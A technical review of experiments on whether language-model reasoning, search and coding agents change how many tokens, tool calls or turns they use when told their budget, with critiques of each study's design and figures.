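Li and colleagues report an average saving of 61 percent. But on GSM8K, training without any reward for budgeting produced almost all of the saving and all of the gain in accuracy. The reward made the most difference on AIME, where it cut the length from 11,095 to 4,288 tokens without lowering accuracy.

One variant of SelfBudgeter kept within 50 percent of the budget it set itself on about 96 percent of the MATH problems. Across MATH500 problems, each additional token in the budget went with about one additional token in the solution. A harder problem would raise both, so this doesn't show that the budget controlled the length. Li and colleagues tested that more directly by filling in the budget themselves, with values from 50 to 2,000. The solutions got longer as the budget rose, but Li and colleagues call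 the slope only moderate, and the fitted lines started higher for the harder problem set. SelfBudgeter had learned from budgets that reflected each problem's difficulty, whereas L1 had learned from random ones, which may be why arbitrary budgets influenced SelfBudgeter less.

### What the number means in commercial products

Developers of commercial agents also define what a budget means, both in their documentation and in the messages their software sends to the model. Anthropic calls its advisory task budget both a cap and a target, but its advice on choosing the number fits a cap better. It tells developers to start from the 99th percentile of what their tasks use without a budget, so nearly every task would normally finish below the number. A repository audit in its documentation ends with 81 percent of the budget left, and the documentation doesn't suggest that the agent should have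 continued.

Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a different control, a hard limit in dollars on what one agent session may spend. The software checks the running cost before each request to the model and pauses the session once the cost reaches the limit. The developer can then raise the limit, and the work resumes where it stopped. The limit goes into a settings field, and the software reports it back to the developer along with the cost so far. The documentation does not describe any step that shows the limit to the model, so a session budget is enforced but apparently not stated to the model.

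In a demonstration in *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026), an agent had to write a brief on the market for software-monitoring tools, with instructions to keep researching until it was confident the brief was complete. With a limit of $0.10, the session paused at $0.12 after 11 tool calls, before the agent had written anything. Avilla raised the limit to $5.00, and the agent finished the brief at a total cost of $1.83. Treating the two stopping points as separate runs would give a budget response of 0.70, even though neither the instructions nor the request mentioned money or told the model it had a budget.

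OpenAI's coding agent Codex shows the model its token budget. A user can give Codex a goal, such as reducing a program's response time below a threshold. Willison (2026) writes in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal* that Codex then keeps working until it judges the goal complete or the token budget runs out. Vaughan (2026) writes in *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* that the message starting each new round of work includes the total budget, the tokens used and the tokens remaining.

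OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* treats this budget as one of several stopping conditions. When Codex reaches it, it should stop substantive work, summarize its progress and name the next useful step. The guide adds that "Reaching a budget limit is not the same as completing the objective." Completion depends on evidence such as passing tests. *Codex /goal Implementation* (patleeman, 2026), a reading of the underlying code, gives an example closing report for a goal achieved after 3,250 of 10,000 tokens. In OpenAI's account, the budget is a limit, and the goal determines how much work to do. The software tells the model to wrap up when the budget runs out, so a tidy ending at that point is partly the result of following that instruction.

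A newer Codex control sets one token limit for an agent and all the sub-agents it starts. *Codex CLI Rollout Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a sample configuration with a 50,000-token limit and reminders when 40,000, 30,000 and smaller amounts remain. In that configuration, tokens the model reads count half as much as tokens it writes. At the limit, the agent finishes its current step and stops.

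### A default, not a fixed understanding

The training of NAVER's reasoning model HyperCLOVA X THINK shows most directly how little a prompt's wording determines whether a number is read as a target or a ceiling. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the developers added "Think for maximum N tokens" to each prompt. They trained the model on L1's exact formula for about 300 steps and then on the maximum formula for about 100. The prompt called the number a maximum throughout, but the model lost reward for stopping below it in the first stage and could gain reward for doing so in the second.

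In both this case and L1, the switch to the maximum formula took far fewer steps than the initial training. Once a model can control its length, it may need little further training to change whether it treats the number as a target or a ceiling. It is therefore risky to generalize from one model to its successor, because a developer could reverse the behavior without changing the prompt users see.

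The budget responses of models without such training are therefore defaults. s1-32B's failure to think longer when given 16,384 tokens shows how that model behaved after its particular training, not that language models in general treat a budget as a limit or cannot treat it as an amount to use. Defaults still matter in practice because most people who type a budget into a prompt cannot train the model first.

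A trained response to a number may also fail to carry over to other tasks or units. L1-Exact followed the number in its prompt much less closely outside mathematics, although the instruction and the unit stayed the same. A model that has learned to pace itself by a token countdown might respond differently to a budget stated in web searches, hours or dollars.

Neither L1 formula teaches a model the scale reading, in which a larger budget is a request for a larger result. Both score an answer only as right or wrong, so a correct answer gets no extra credit for being more thorough. Teaching the scale reading would require tasks whose results can differ in size or depth, and a score that depends on how well the amount of work matches what the person wanted.

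## Do search agents use more tool calls when they are told they have more?

A budget of tool calls should be easier for a model to follow than a budget of tokens, because the software that runs the calls can report a running total, while the model would have to estimate the length of its own text. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, tested web search agents under limits of 3 to 200 calls. They conclude that agents make better use of a larger budget once they can see how much remains.

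The plain agent follows ReAct, a common version of the agent loop in which the model writes out its reasoning before each tool call. Its search tool returns ten results per query, each with a title, a snippet and a web address. Its browse tool fetches the content of a page. Each tool has its own limit, and the software ends the run when the agent reaches either one.

### The plain agent under different limits

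Liu and colleagues ran this agent on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that take persistent searching to answer. They used two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Model | Limit per tool | Searches per question | Questions that reached the search limit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.2% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.8% | 12.4% |
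| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.8% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.6% | 10.0% |

The plain Gemini 2.5 Pro agent made almost the same number of searches at every limit. Liu and colleagues call this a rigid strategy that takes no account of the budget, but the agent probably did not know its budget. They print the prompt for the version that sees its budget but not the plain agent's prompt, and they describe the plain agent as "unaware of unused resources". If the plain agent was not told its limit, the result shows only how much Gemini 2.5 Pro searches by default and is no evidence that models ignore stated budgets.

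As with an unseen token limit, the small increases in the table could arise solely because the lower limit cut some runs short. About 9 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs reached the limit of 30. If each of those runs had made about 5 more searches under the higher limit, the average would have risen by the observed 0.47. Gemini 2.5 Flash's increase would require about 17 more searches from each run that reached 30. Flash's budget response between 30 and 100 is 0.23, which could look like a mild tendency to spend more when more is available.

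*DeepStress* (2026) ran search agents under a limit of 100 calls, then recalculated their scores as if the limit had been lower. The share of correct answers rose with the recalculated limit, quickly for some systems and gradually for others. Because no agent actually worked under the lower limits, the curves show only how many calls each system normally makes before finishing.

### What the Budget Tracker tells the agent

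The Budget Tracker is a small addition to the plain agent. After every tool result, it inserts text with the number of searches and page visits used and the number remaining.

The count comes with advice. The block itself ends with "Make the best use of the available resources." The prompt at the start of the run also tells the model to adapt its strategy to the share of the budget that remains:

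| Budget remaining | Searches to send at once | Pages to visit | Stated goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 3 to 5 | up to 2 or 3 | Explore broadly |
| 30% to 70% | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 | Close the main gaps |
| 10% to 30% | 1 | at most 1 | Check one critical fact or finish |
| Under 10% | 1, only if essential | 1, only if essential | Answer, or write "None" |

The bands are percentages, so this advice calls for more searching when the budget is larger. Suppose an agent always sends the smallest recommended batch and stops after five rounds. With a budget of 10, it sends 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 queries, which uses up the budget. With a budget of 100, it sends 3 queries in every round, or 15 in total. Its budget response between those two budgets is 0.18, even though it only followed a table and did not judge how much work the person wanted.

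With a budget of 100 searches, a model that usually makes about 14, as Gemini 2.5 Pro does, would stay in the top band and be advised to explore broadly the whole time.

Liu and colleagues' table lists the tracker agent's tool calls on BrowseComp only for a limit of 10, so it doesn't show whether the agent makes more calls when told it has a higher limit. At that limit the agent averaged 8.48 searches and 1.09 page visits, against 7.87 and 0.60 for the plain agent. Its accuracy was 12.8 percent, about the same as the plain agent's at a limit of 100. The tracker also improved accuracy at a limit of 100 for all three models on all three sets of search questions, though the gains were often small compared with the variation between runs. Those gains could come from choosing searches more carefully, so they don't show that the agent made more tool calls.

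### The conversational test

Liu and colleagues do report calls at several limits for a different kind of agent. In the retail part of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, an agent talks with a customer and uses tools to resolve the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash played both roles in 114 tasks. One limit covered all the agent's tool calls, and the table adds the budget response between neighboring limits:

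| | Calls at limit 10 | Calls at limit 30 | Calls at limit 50 | Response, 10 to 30 | Response, 30 to 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 6.29 | 6.59 | 6.59 | 0.04 | 0 |
| With Budget Tracker | 5.38 | 6.66 | 6.82 | 0.19 | 0.05 |

The agent with the tracker did respond to the limit, mostly by making fewer calls when the budget was tight. At a limit of 10, it made 14 percent fewer calls than the plain agent but completed more tasks, 55.5 percent against 47.8. One likely reason is that it could see the limit approaching and finished the essential steps before the software stopped it.

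When the stated limit rose from 30 tool calls to 50, the agent with the tracker made only 0.16 more calls on average, and the share of the limit it used fell from 22 to 14 percent. Both limits were more than four times what it used. An agent that treated the limit as a target would have gone from 30 calls to 50. The results therefore fit an agent that treats the limit as a ceiling, though it may also scale its effort very slightly with the limit.

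Even that small increase may be due to chance. The plain agent's results at limits of 30 and 50 are identical in every column, including cost, which suggests that the same runs were used for both. If so, the results don't show how much the averages vary by chance. Chance seems to matter, because the share of tasks the tracker agent completed in all four attempts rose from 28.9 percent at 30 to 36.0 percent at 50, while its calls rose by 2 percent. Liu and colleagues also tested the tracker on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, with limits of 50 and 70 calls.

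### BATS and the 87 searches

The highest spending in the paper comes from a larger system called BATS, short for Budget Aware Test-time Scaling. It adds planning and verification to the tracker, and it works through a question as follows:

1. The model sorts the clues in the question into those that can produce candidate answers and those that are useful only for checking a candidate. It then writes a plan as a branching checklist.
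2. The model searches and reads pages, updating the checklist as it goes. The tracker keeps it informed of the remaining budget.
3. When the model proposes an answer, a separate verification prompt asks for a check of every clue and one of three decisions. "Success" means the answer satisfies all the clues. "Continue" means the line of work is promising and enough budget remains to correct it. "Pivot" means the agent should abandon the current plan and try another.
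4. After a success, the software saves the answer and starts a new attempt. A pivot also starts a new attempt, with a summary of what went wrong.
5. When one of the tool budgets runs out, a model chooses the best of the saved answers.

With Gemini 2.5 Pro and a limit of 100 calls per tool, BATS averaged 87.3 searches and 13.6 page visits per BrowseComp question. It answered 24.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 12.6 percent for the plain agent. The cost per question rose from about 10 cents to $1.10.

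The fourth step accounts for the 87 percent search utilization, which could otherwise look like agents searching more because they were told they had more searches. Even after the agent finds an answer that satisfies every clue, the software starts another attempt. According to the pseudocode, the loop stops only when a budget runs out. Average utilization is below 100 percent, so some runs must have ended with searches left, either because the page visits ran out first or for a reason the pseudocode omits.

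For comparison, Liu and colleagues ran the plain agent on a question repeatedly until its budget ran out, then took a majority vote among the answers. This system also uses up whatever it is given, even though the model doesn't need to know how large the budget is.

They also applied budget forcing to tool calls. Whenever the agent proposed an answer, the software added a message that began with "Wait" and told the agent that it had tool budget left and should use more searches and page visits before concluding. This continued until the agent had declined to use a tool five times in a row. The plain agent's accuracy improved and then levelled off, while the agent with the tracker kept improving for longer. The agents again made the extra calls because they were directly told to, and an agent that declines five times in a row is not acting as if it must use the remaining budget.

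### When BATS may stop early

Liu and colleagues ran another version of BATS that stops at the first answer to pass verification, rather than being forced to make new attempts after a success. They tested it with Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp-ZH, a set of 289 Chinese questions, at limits from 3 to 200 calls for each tool.

BATS made more searches and page visits as the limit rose, and its accuracy rose from 29.8 percent at a limit of 3 to 37.4 percent at 200. The plain agent averaged fewer than 0.1 page visits per question, and its accuracy never exceeded 30.7 percent. BATS exceeded 30.7 percent with a limit of 5.

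This is better evidence of a budget response than the 87 searches, since the agent may stop with most of its budget unused. But part of the increase still comes from the rules. An answer with even one unconfirmed clue doesn't count as a success. The verification prompt lists a sufficient remaining budget as a condition for continuing on the same path, and an insufficient one as a reason to change plans. It also states that an answer is believed to exist. If the agent can't solve a question to the verifier's satisfaction, it keeps working until the budget is gone, so a higher limit leads to more work on every such question.

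The effect on the average can be large. Suppose an agent finds a verified answer after 10 searches on half the questions and never finds one on the other half, so it keeps searching until it reaches the limit. It would average 20 searches at a limit of 30 and 105 at a limit of 200. Its budget response would be 0.87, even though it makes no judgement about the budget.

Liu and colleagues also offer example runs as evidence that the model adapts. With a large budget, the agent remarks on how much it has left and chooses a broad search, while with a small one it writes a few precise queries. However, the prompt tells it to "ADAPT your strategy dynamically to the current budget state" and to justify each choice of tool by the remaining budget. The examples therefore show that Gemini 2.5 Pro can follow this advice, but not what it would have done if the prompt had only stated the remaining budget.

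The experiments don't separate the effect of the tool-call count from that of the advice on how much to search, because Liu and colleagues report no version of BATS that keeps the count and drops the advice. They did remove planning, verification, or both, and removing both lowered BrowseComp accuracy from 18.7 to 14.6 percent in the version that stops early.

### Later tests with less advice

Several experiments from 2026 come closer to that design. Dragic, Rio and Ifrah (2026), in *Schema-Agnostic Graph Reasoning Agent for Hybrid Knowledge Graphs*, tested an agent that answers questions about a fictional bicycle factory by searching linked records and database tables. They told the agent, which ran on DeepSeek V4-Flash, its tool-call budget at the start and warned it after it had used about 80 percent. They enforced budgets of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 calls.

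Once the budget was large enough for nearly all the questions, raising it further had little effect on tool use. The average settled at about 11 rounds of tool use on a set of 148 questions and about 13 on a set of 258. An agent that treated the budget as a target would have increased its use by two thirds when the budget rose from 30 to 50. Accuracy also levelled off at a budget of about 30 calls.

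The small budgets also had less influence than one might expect. At a budget of 10, the agent ran out of calls without volunteering an answer on 62 of the 148 questions and 118 of the 258. An agent that was good at treating the budget as a limit would usually have stopped when warned, with about two calls left, and answered with what it had. DeepSeek V4-Flash may have tried to do this and misjudged, or it may have paid little attention to the budget at any size. We can't tell which, because Dragic and colleagues don't print the wording of the budget message and didn't test a comparison agent without one.

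In *One Policy, Any Budget*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) give the wording of their prompt: "You have a total of {B} searches available", where B is the budget. The prompt includes an instruction to continue until the agent has sufficient information, but no advice on how many searches to use. They used it with AnySearch, their method for training small models to search under a budget. In the first phase of training, the model sees a running count and instructions to weigh each search against what remains. The second phase removes both and leaves only the total.

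Part of the training reward is for unused budget. For a correct answer, that part starts from (B − U) ÷ B, where B is the number of searches allowed and U is the number used, so using one search out of four gives 0.75 and using three gives 0.25. The reward also favors the correct attempt that used the fewest searches. Like the maximum formula that Aggarwal and Welleck used for L1-Max, this reward discourages a model from treating the budget as a target.

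Sun and colleagues nevertheless say the trained agent adjusts its searching in proportion to the budget. They illustrate this with a question about when the French reached the region around Philipsburg in the Caribbean. With a budget of 6, AnySearch made four searches and found the right year, 1625. Search-R1, which was trained to search but not given budget training, stopped after two and answered 1631, the year the Dutch founded the town. In another example, with a budget of 3, AnySearch made only two searches, but the question was different and easier, about the religion of the inventor of the polio vaccine.

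Their efficiency figures do not support the description. They report accuracy and "tool productivity", which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of searches. Dividing accuracy by productivity therefore gives the average number of searches per question. For the versions built on the model Qwen2.5-7B, the results are:

| Question set | AnySearch, budget 4 | AnySearch, budget 6 | Search-R1, budget 4 | Search-R1, budget 6 |
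|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1.27 | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.77 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 1.25 | 1.17 | 1.65 | 1.66 |
| MuSiQue | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.56 | 1.38 |
| Bamboogle | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.77 | 1.78 |

Averaged over the four sets, the budget response is −0.15 for AnySearch and 0.03 for Search-R1. AnySearch was slightly more accurate with the larger budget on every set, but not because it searched more. The four searches in the Philipsburg example are more than three times AnySearch's average.

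Search-R1 is the more informative of the two agents about how an agent responds to a stated budget by default, because no one had trained it to save searches. Sun and colleagues gave every agent its budget in the prompt, and Search-R1 used less than half of even the smaller one. With the larger budget, its use rose by 17 percent on HotpotQA but fell by 12 percent on MuSiQue. However, the test covers a narrow range, since the larger budget of 6 is only one and a half times the smaller budget of 4.

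Sun and colleagues also reran BATS on three small models, and it did poorly. With Qwen2.5-7B it averaged 22.7 percent across seven question sets, below the 26.6 percent of an agent with no tracker or extra training. The tracker's benefit may depend on the model already being good at following long instructions. Another replication, in *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), replaced the separate limits for each tool with one budget covering tools at different prices.

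In two other studies, the model had less freedom to decide how to respond to its budget. McCleary and Ghawaly (2026), in *Quantifying the Accuracy and Cost Impact of Design Decisions*, showed agents their remaining searches at every step and found that accuracy rose up to about three searches and then levelled off. But they removed the search tool when the allowance ran out, and apart from an unlimited setting they tried only limits of 1, 2 and 3. Fang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Budget Control for LLM Search Agents*, used software to make the decision instead of the model. The software scores the options of searching, breaking up the question and answering, and penalizes the first two when the budget is tight, so the agent's spending depends on the budget through a formula.

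Agents also don't reliably stay within a stated budget. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026), a study from Apple, found that agents often exceed the budget in their prompt unless their training penalized overspending. This finding and the runs that Dragic and colleagues' agent failed to finish make it hard to conclude that agents treat the budget as a strict ceiling by default. Some of these agents may work until they have an answer, regardless of the stated budget.

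Like the math problems given to reasoning models, the questions in these tests give agents little chance to show whether they treat a stated budget as a sign of how much work to do. If the answer to a question is the year 1625, an agent that has already found it can only confirm it with 50 more searches.

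## Does telling a coding agent its token budget change what it spends?

Budgets are easier to study in coding agents than in search agents, because tests can show whether a program works. In three experiments, coding agents were told how much they could use. Two experiments gave the budget in tokens, and stating it made little or no difference to what the agents spent. The third gave it in tool calls. Stating the budget again left spending about the same, but the agents solved far more tasks.

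### A placebo for the budget sentence

Nabi and colleagues gave agents small faulty Python programs to repair. In each round, the model wrote a complete corrected program and the software ran it against hidden tests. The software then reported how many tests passed, but not which ones failed, and the model tried again. The main experiment used qwen3-coder-30B, an open 30-billion-parameter model, on 136 programs. Each program had four runs in each of five conditions, for a total of 544 runs per condition. Including preliminary and follow-up runs, the study had 5,835 runs.

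The budget was 1,532 tokens, twice what one attempt was estimated to use. Some prompts contained a budget sentence, which began "This task has a total budget of", followed by the number and a note that input and output both count. Other prompts contained a placebo, a neutral sentence of similar length describing the task as "one item in a batch of automated program-repair evaluations run on this system".

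| Sentence in the prompt | 1,532-token cap enforced | Runs solved | Tokens per run | Tokens per solved run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73.5% | 10,088 | 13,720 |
| Budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 | 12,136 |
| None | Yes | 53.5% | 630 | 1,179 |
| Neutral | Yes | 60.7% | 602 | 992 |
| Budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 | 1,053 |

Enforcing the cap had by far the largest effect. When the prompt had no sentence about the budget, enforcement lowered the share of solved runs by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens per solved run to about a twelfth.

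In the capped rows, the share of tasks solved was 2.8 points lower with the budget sentence than with the neutral placebo sentence (95 percent confidence interval for the difference, −6.2 to +0.7). The true effect could be a modest loss or nothing, but a large benefit is very unlikely. Without the placebo, the budget sentence would have seemed to help, because agents that saw it solved 4.4 points more than agents that saw no sentence, a gap that chance would rarely produce. The neutral sentence raised the share by 7.2 points over no sentence.

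Oddly, a sentence about a batch of evaluations helped a model repair programs. Nabi and colleagues think this probably happened because any added sentence, whatever its subject, changes what the model writes. But they tested only one neutral sentence, so they can't rule out that mentioning an evaluation made the difference.

They had predicted that announcing the budget would reduce waste and do no harm. They based this on research showing that people tend to perform better with specific, difficult goals when they can track their progress. One follow-up gave agents similar feedback by reporting the remaining tokens in every round. Agents with this countdown succeeded in 58.0 percent of runs, compared with 58.7 percent for agents that saw a neutral line in its place. Other versions told the model to plan its work, warned that exceeding the budget would end the attempt, or stated a lower number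 that left out tokens the software held in reserve. Success rates for these versions ranged from 54.3 to 58.7 percent. With 138 runs per version, the follow-ups could have missed a small effect.

The study also shows how easily a chance result can look like a benefit. On a smaller set of 18 programs, agents did 7.4 points better when told about a very tight cap. When Nabi and colleagues repeated the comparison on the 136 programs with a cap of 1,000 tokens, agents given the budget sentence did 4.2 points worse than those given the neutral one.

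Under these caps, an agent had little opportunity to benefit from knowing its budget. The software refused to start an attempt if rereading the conversation and writing a reply of up to 512 tokens might exceed the cap. If the first attempt used 600 tokens, a second would need about 600 more to reread the conversation, plus the 512 reserved for the reply, for a total of 1,712. The software would block it, even though the agent had used less than half of its 1,532 tokens. Any first attempt that used more than about 510 tokens was therefore also the last, and an agent in that position had little use for knowing its budget except as a reason to write a shorter answer.

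### What happened when nothing enforced the budget

The uncapped runs are better evidence of how a model responds to the number itself. When agents were told they had 1,532 tokens but nothing enforced the limit, they averaged 9,281 per run, about six times the stated budget. Without the sentence stating the budget, they averaged 10,088. Including it was associated with an 8 percent drop in token use, but probably not because the agents were trying to save tokens.

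Most of the tokens came from runs that never found a fix and continued to the hidden safety stop at 40,000 tokens. There were 136 such runs without the budget sentence and 121 with it. Over 544 runs, the difference between the two averages comes to about 439,000 tokens. The 15 runs that no longer reached the stop would account for all of it if each saved about 29,000 tokens, and a run that finds a fix on its first or second attempt can save more than that.

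The share of solved runs supports the same conclusion, since it rose from 73.5 to 76.5 percent, or by about 16 runs. Spending seems to have fallen because more runs succeeded, not because agents spent less on failing runs. The extra successes may also have nothing to do with the budget, because the experiment didn't test the neutral sentence without a cap, and under the cap that sentence improved results more than the budget sentence did.

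The sixfold overrun is an average, and it is high because about a quarter of the uncapped runs used many times the stated budget. A typical run probably stayed within the budget, since more than half of the runs with a silent cap found a fix within 1,532 tokens.

Those agents also had no good way to respect a limit, so it would be too harsh to say they disregarded one. After each failed program, the software prompted the model for another, up to ten times. The model had no command for submitting what it had and stopping. It could have ended a run by sending three replies without code, but that would have meant giving up. In each of the three capped conditions, the solved runs and the runs stopped at the cap add up to the full 544, so no agent ended a run early.

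An agent that treated the number as a target could not have acted on it either, because the run ended as soon as a program passed the tests. The experiment therefore can't separate the three readings of a stated budget, but it does show that the sentence saved very little in this kind of loop, at least with this model. The second model, the smaller qwen3-4B, provides almost no further evidence, since it succeeded in 11.1 percent of its runs without a cap and none with one. Nabi and colleagues ran compressed versions of both open models on ordinary processors, and they caution that leading commercial models might respond differently.

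### Ramp's token counter

Ramp's *Coding agents ignore their own budgets* describes a test of GPT-5.4, a commercial OpenAI model, on larger tasks. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports and feature requests from open-source Python projects. The agent worked in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately simple harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). The model's only tool is a command line, and it decides when to submit its work. Unlike the agents in the repair loop, it could therefore respond to a budget by changing when it stopped.

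The budget was 50,000 tokens, and the prompt contained a live counter, such as "You have used 11,431 of your 50,000 token budget." The message then gave how many tokens were left and warned that the software would stop an agent that went over, so its work would not be submitted and it would fail the task.

Ramp found no reference to the budget in more than 14,000 messages from several model families. Success rate, average spending and number of turns (rounds of the agent loop) did not change meaningfully. Adding a score that fell as the agent used more tokens made no visible difference. Ramp also gave the agent a tool for requesting a larger budget, and the agent never used it in more than 5,000 turns.

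The lack of any mention of the budget is the weakest evidence that the agents ignored it. A model can take account of a number without mentioning it, and a reasoning model may consider its budget in reasoning that never appears in its messages. The agents' unchanged spending is better evidence. They also never used the request tool, which is hard to reconcile with watching the budget, because running out meant losing the work and a request might have prevented that.

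Ramp doesn't report average spending with or without the counter, the number of runs in this comparison or a margin of error. The missing averages matter most because if most tasks took fewer than 50,000 tokens, an agent that treated the budget as a ceiling would have had no reason to change. Ramp says it chose that budget to leave room for work while still forcing decisions about extra spending, so at least some runs must have reached it.

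Ramp also has a commercial interest in the result. It sells companies software for managing their spending, and it concludes that a separate system should control an agent's spending. This isn't a reason to dismiss the finding, which agrees with the academic experiment on tokens, but an independent replication with full figures would be stronger evidence.

In a further test, Ramp paused the agent at the limit and made it choose between continuing with a larger budget and stopping. The agent chose to continue 97 percent of the time when the instructions presented continuing as the default, and 79 percent when they presented the two options neutrally. It gave coherent reasons for its choices, so it could discuss its budget when it had to. But an 18-point change from the wording alone suggests that those reasons did not rest on a firm view of whether more spending was worthwhile. Stopping also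 meant leaving the assigned task unfinished, which would push an agent to continue whatever it thought of the budget.

### The Budget Tracker on the same tasks

Liu and colleagues got a very different result with the same harness and 500 tasks. They used Gemini 3 Flash Preview and limited tool calls, each of which is one command. They also gave some agents the Budget Tracker, the running count with advice that they had built for search agents.

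| | Limit | Tasks solved | Calls used | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 50 | 36.8% | 46.0 | 18.50¢ |
| Plain agent | 60 | 53.2% | 50.7 | 20.40¢ |
| Plain agent | 70 | 63.0% | 53.6 | 21.59¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 50 | 55.4% | 45.7 | 18.88¢ |
| With Budget Tracker | 70 | 70.0% | 55.1 | 23.31¢ |

With a limit of 50 calls, the tracker raised the share of tasks solved from 36.8 to 55.4 percent. The average number of calls barely changed, from 46.0 to 45.7, so measuring spending alone would have missed the improvement. Agents with the tracker also did slightly better than agents without it that were allowed ten more calls.

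The likely explanation is that more agents finished in time. When the limit rose from 50 to 60 calls, the plain agent's average rose by 4.7. No run could gain more than 10 calls from that change, so unless chance played a large part, the software must have stopped at least 47 percent of the runs at the lower limit. Agents in this harness have to submit their work explicitly, so one that is stopped early can leave useful work unsubmitted. *Steer, Don't Solve* (Gandhi, Xie and colleagues, 2026), which used the same harness, added reminders near the end of a 150-step limit to prevent this.

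Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, ran into the same problem with a limit of 120 commands. They changed the harness to report how many commands the agent had used, because without the count "agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing". This remark about their setup closely matches the tracker result, though it isn't a measured comparison. It also suggests that the harness doesn't show this count by default. If Liu and colleagues kept that default, which they don't specify, their plain agents had a limit they could not see.

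If the tracker helps by getting agents to submit in time, it should help less when the limit is looser and the software cuts off fewer runs. The gain did shrink, from 18.6 points at the tighter limit to 7.0 points at a limit of 70.

Submitting in time helps only when the work is nearly right. Gandhi and colleagues paired the model Qwen3-32B with a small second model that pointed out errors and reminded it of the step limit. The share of runs that ended in a submission rose from 74.8 to 90.0 percent, but the share of tasks solved rose only from 8.8 to 10.2 percent. Once they trained the second model, agents solved 11.4 percent of tasks while submitting no more often than they had without the second model. Gemini 3 Flash Preview was much stronger to begin with, solving 63 percent of the tasks with 70 calls and no tracker.

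### Why the counter and the tracker gave different results

Neither Ramp nor Liu and colleagues found that showing an agent its budget changed its usage much. But Ramp saw no change in the success rate, while the tracker in Liu and colleagues' experiment added 18.6 points at the tighter limit. Several differences between the experiments could explain the different outcomes.

An agent can plan more easily with a budget of calls than with a budget of tokens. If it has ten calls left, it knows that it can run ten more commands. Ramp's counter added up the tokens for the agent, but an agent that knows it has 38,569 tokens left may still not know how many more commands it can run. Suppose each command and its output add 1,000 tokens to the conversation. If each token counts once, a budget of 50,000 covers 50 commands. If everything the model rereads also counts, the tenth command alone uses 10,000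 tokens, and the budget covers only nine. The counter's statement that all tokens count doesn't make clear which method applies.

Nabi and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own result. They note that an agent can count its remaining actions exactly, so telling it about a limit on actions might help where a token budget did not. They propose repeating their experiment with action limits.

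The tracker also includes advice. Liu and colleagues used almost the same prompt as for their search agents, changing the wording only to fit the command line. Ramp's message included the budget and the penalty for exceeding it, but no plan. Some of the tracker's gain may therefore come from agents following the advice, and as with the search agents, Liu and colleagues did not test the count without the advice. Ma and colleagues' observation suggests that a count of commands may be enough, because their message included no advice.

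The models also differed, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview may use budget information better than GPT-5.4 does. But Ramp says its 14,000 messages came from several model families, which makes it less likely that the null result is due to one model ignoring the information.

The tracker experiment had no placebo. A single irrelevant sentence raised the results of the agents that repaired small programs by 7.2 points, and the tracker adds far more text than that, including general guidance on how to work. Some of its 18.6-point gain could therefore come from the added text rather than the budget information. But the size of the gain, and the fact that it shrank at a looser limit, suggest that the budget information also helped. The counter that Ramp added to its prompts also changed nothing, so an added sentence may have less effect on larger models. Testing a version of the tracker that gave the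 same general guidance but reported an irrelevant count would show how much of the improvement depends on the budget information.

### Whether agents take fewer turns when told they have fewer

The tracker result shows that a visible limit can help agents use a fixed number of calls better, but it is less informative about whether seeing a larger limit leads them to make more calls. When the limit rose from 50 to 70, agents with the tracker went from 45.7 calls to 55.1, a budget response of 0.56. Agents without the tracker had a response of 0.45 over the same range, so most of the increase probably comes from the software cutting off fewer runs. The agents with the tracker used 91 percent of the smaller limit and 79 percent of the larger one, so they did not simply work until the calls ran out.

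Gao and Peng (2025), in *More with Less*, tested turn limits on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks. With no limit, the median run took 52 turns for Claude 4 Sonnet, 49.5 for GPT 4.1 and 28.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They then set limits based on these runs and showed the agent after every step how many turns it had left. With the limit at the 75th percentile, costs fell by 24 to 68 percent and the share of tasks solved hardly changed.

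Gemini 2.5 Pro had the largest saving, 68 percent, and its solve rate rose by about three percent. Gao and Peng suggest that moderate urgency made the model more efficient. The reminder may have helped, but a limit at the 75th percentile also, by definition, cuts off the longest and most expensive quarter of the unrestricted runs. Gao and Peng changed the limit and the reminder together, so their result doesn't show how much of the saving came from a change in the model's behavior.

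In another part of their study, an agent first received a small allowance of turns, such as the 25th percentile of the unrestricted runs. If it used up those turns without finishing, the software announced a single extension, for example to the median. This cost 12 to 24 percent less than a fixed limit, with similar or better solve rates. Gao and Peng credit the saving to giving extra turns only to the tasks that need them.

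That explanation is incomplete, because an agent with a fixed limit can also stop as soon as it finishes, and unused turns cost nothing. If the fixed limit equals the extended one, as Gao and Peng's description implies, both agents can take up to the same number of turns and differ mainly in the limit they see at the start. The lower cost then suggests that agents finish sooner when told they have fewer turns, an effect neither token experiment found. But the comparison doesn't isolate that effect. The extension message also urged the agent to complete the task, and Gao and Peng allowed up to three attempts at each task, so fewer failed attempts could also have lowered the cost.

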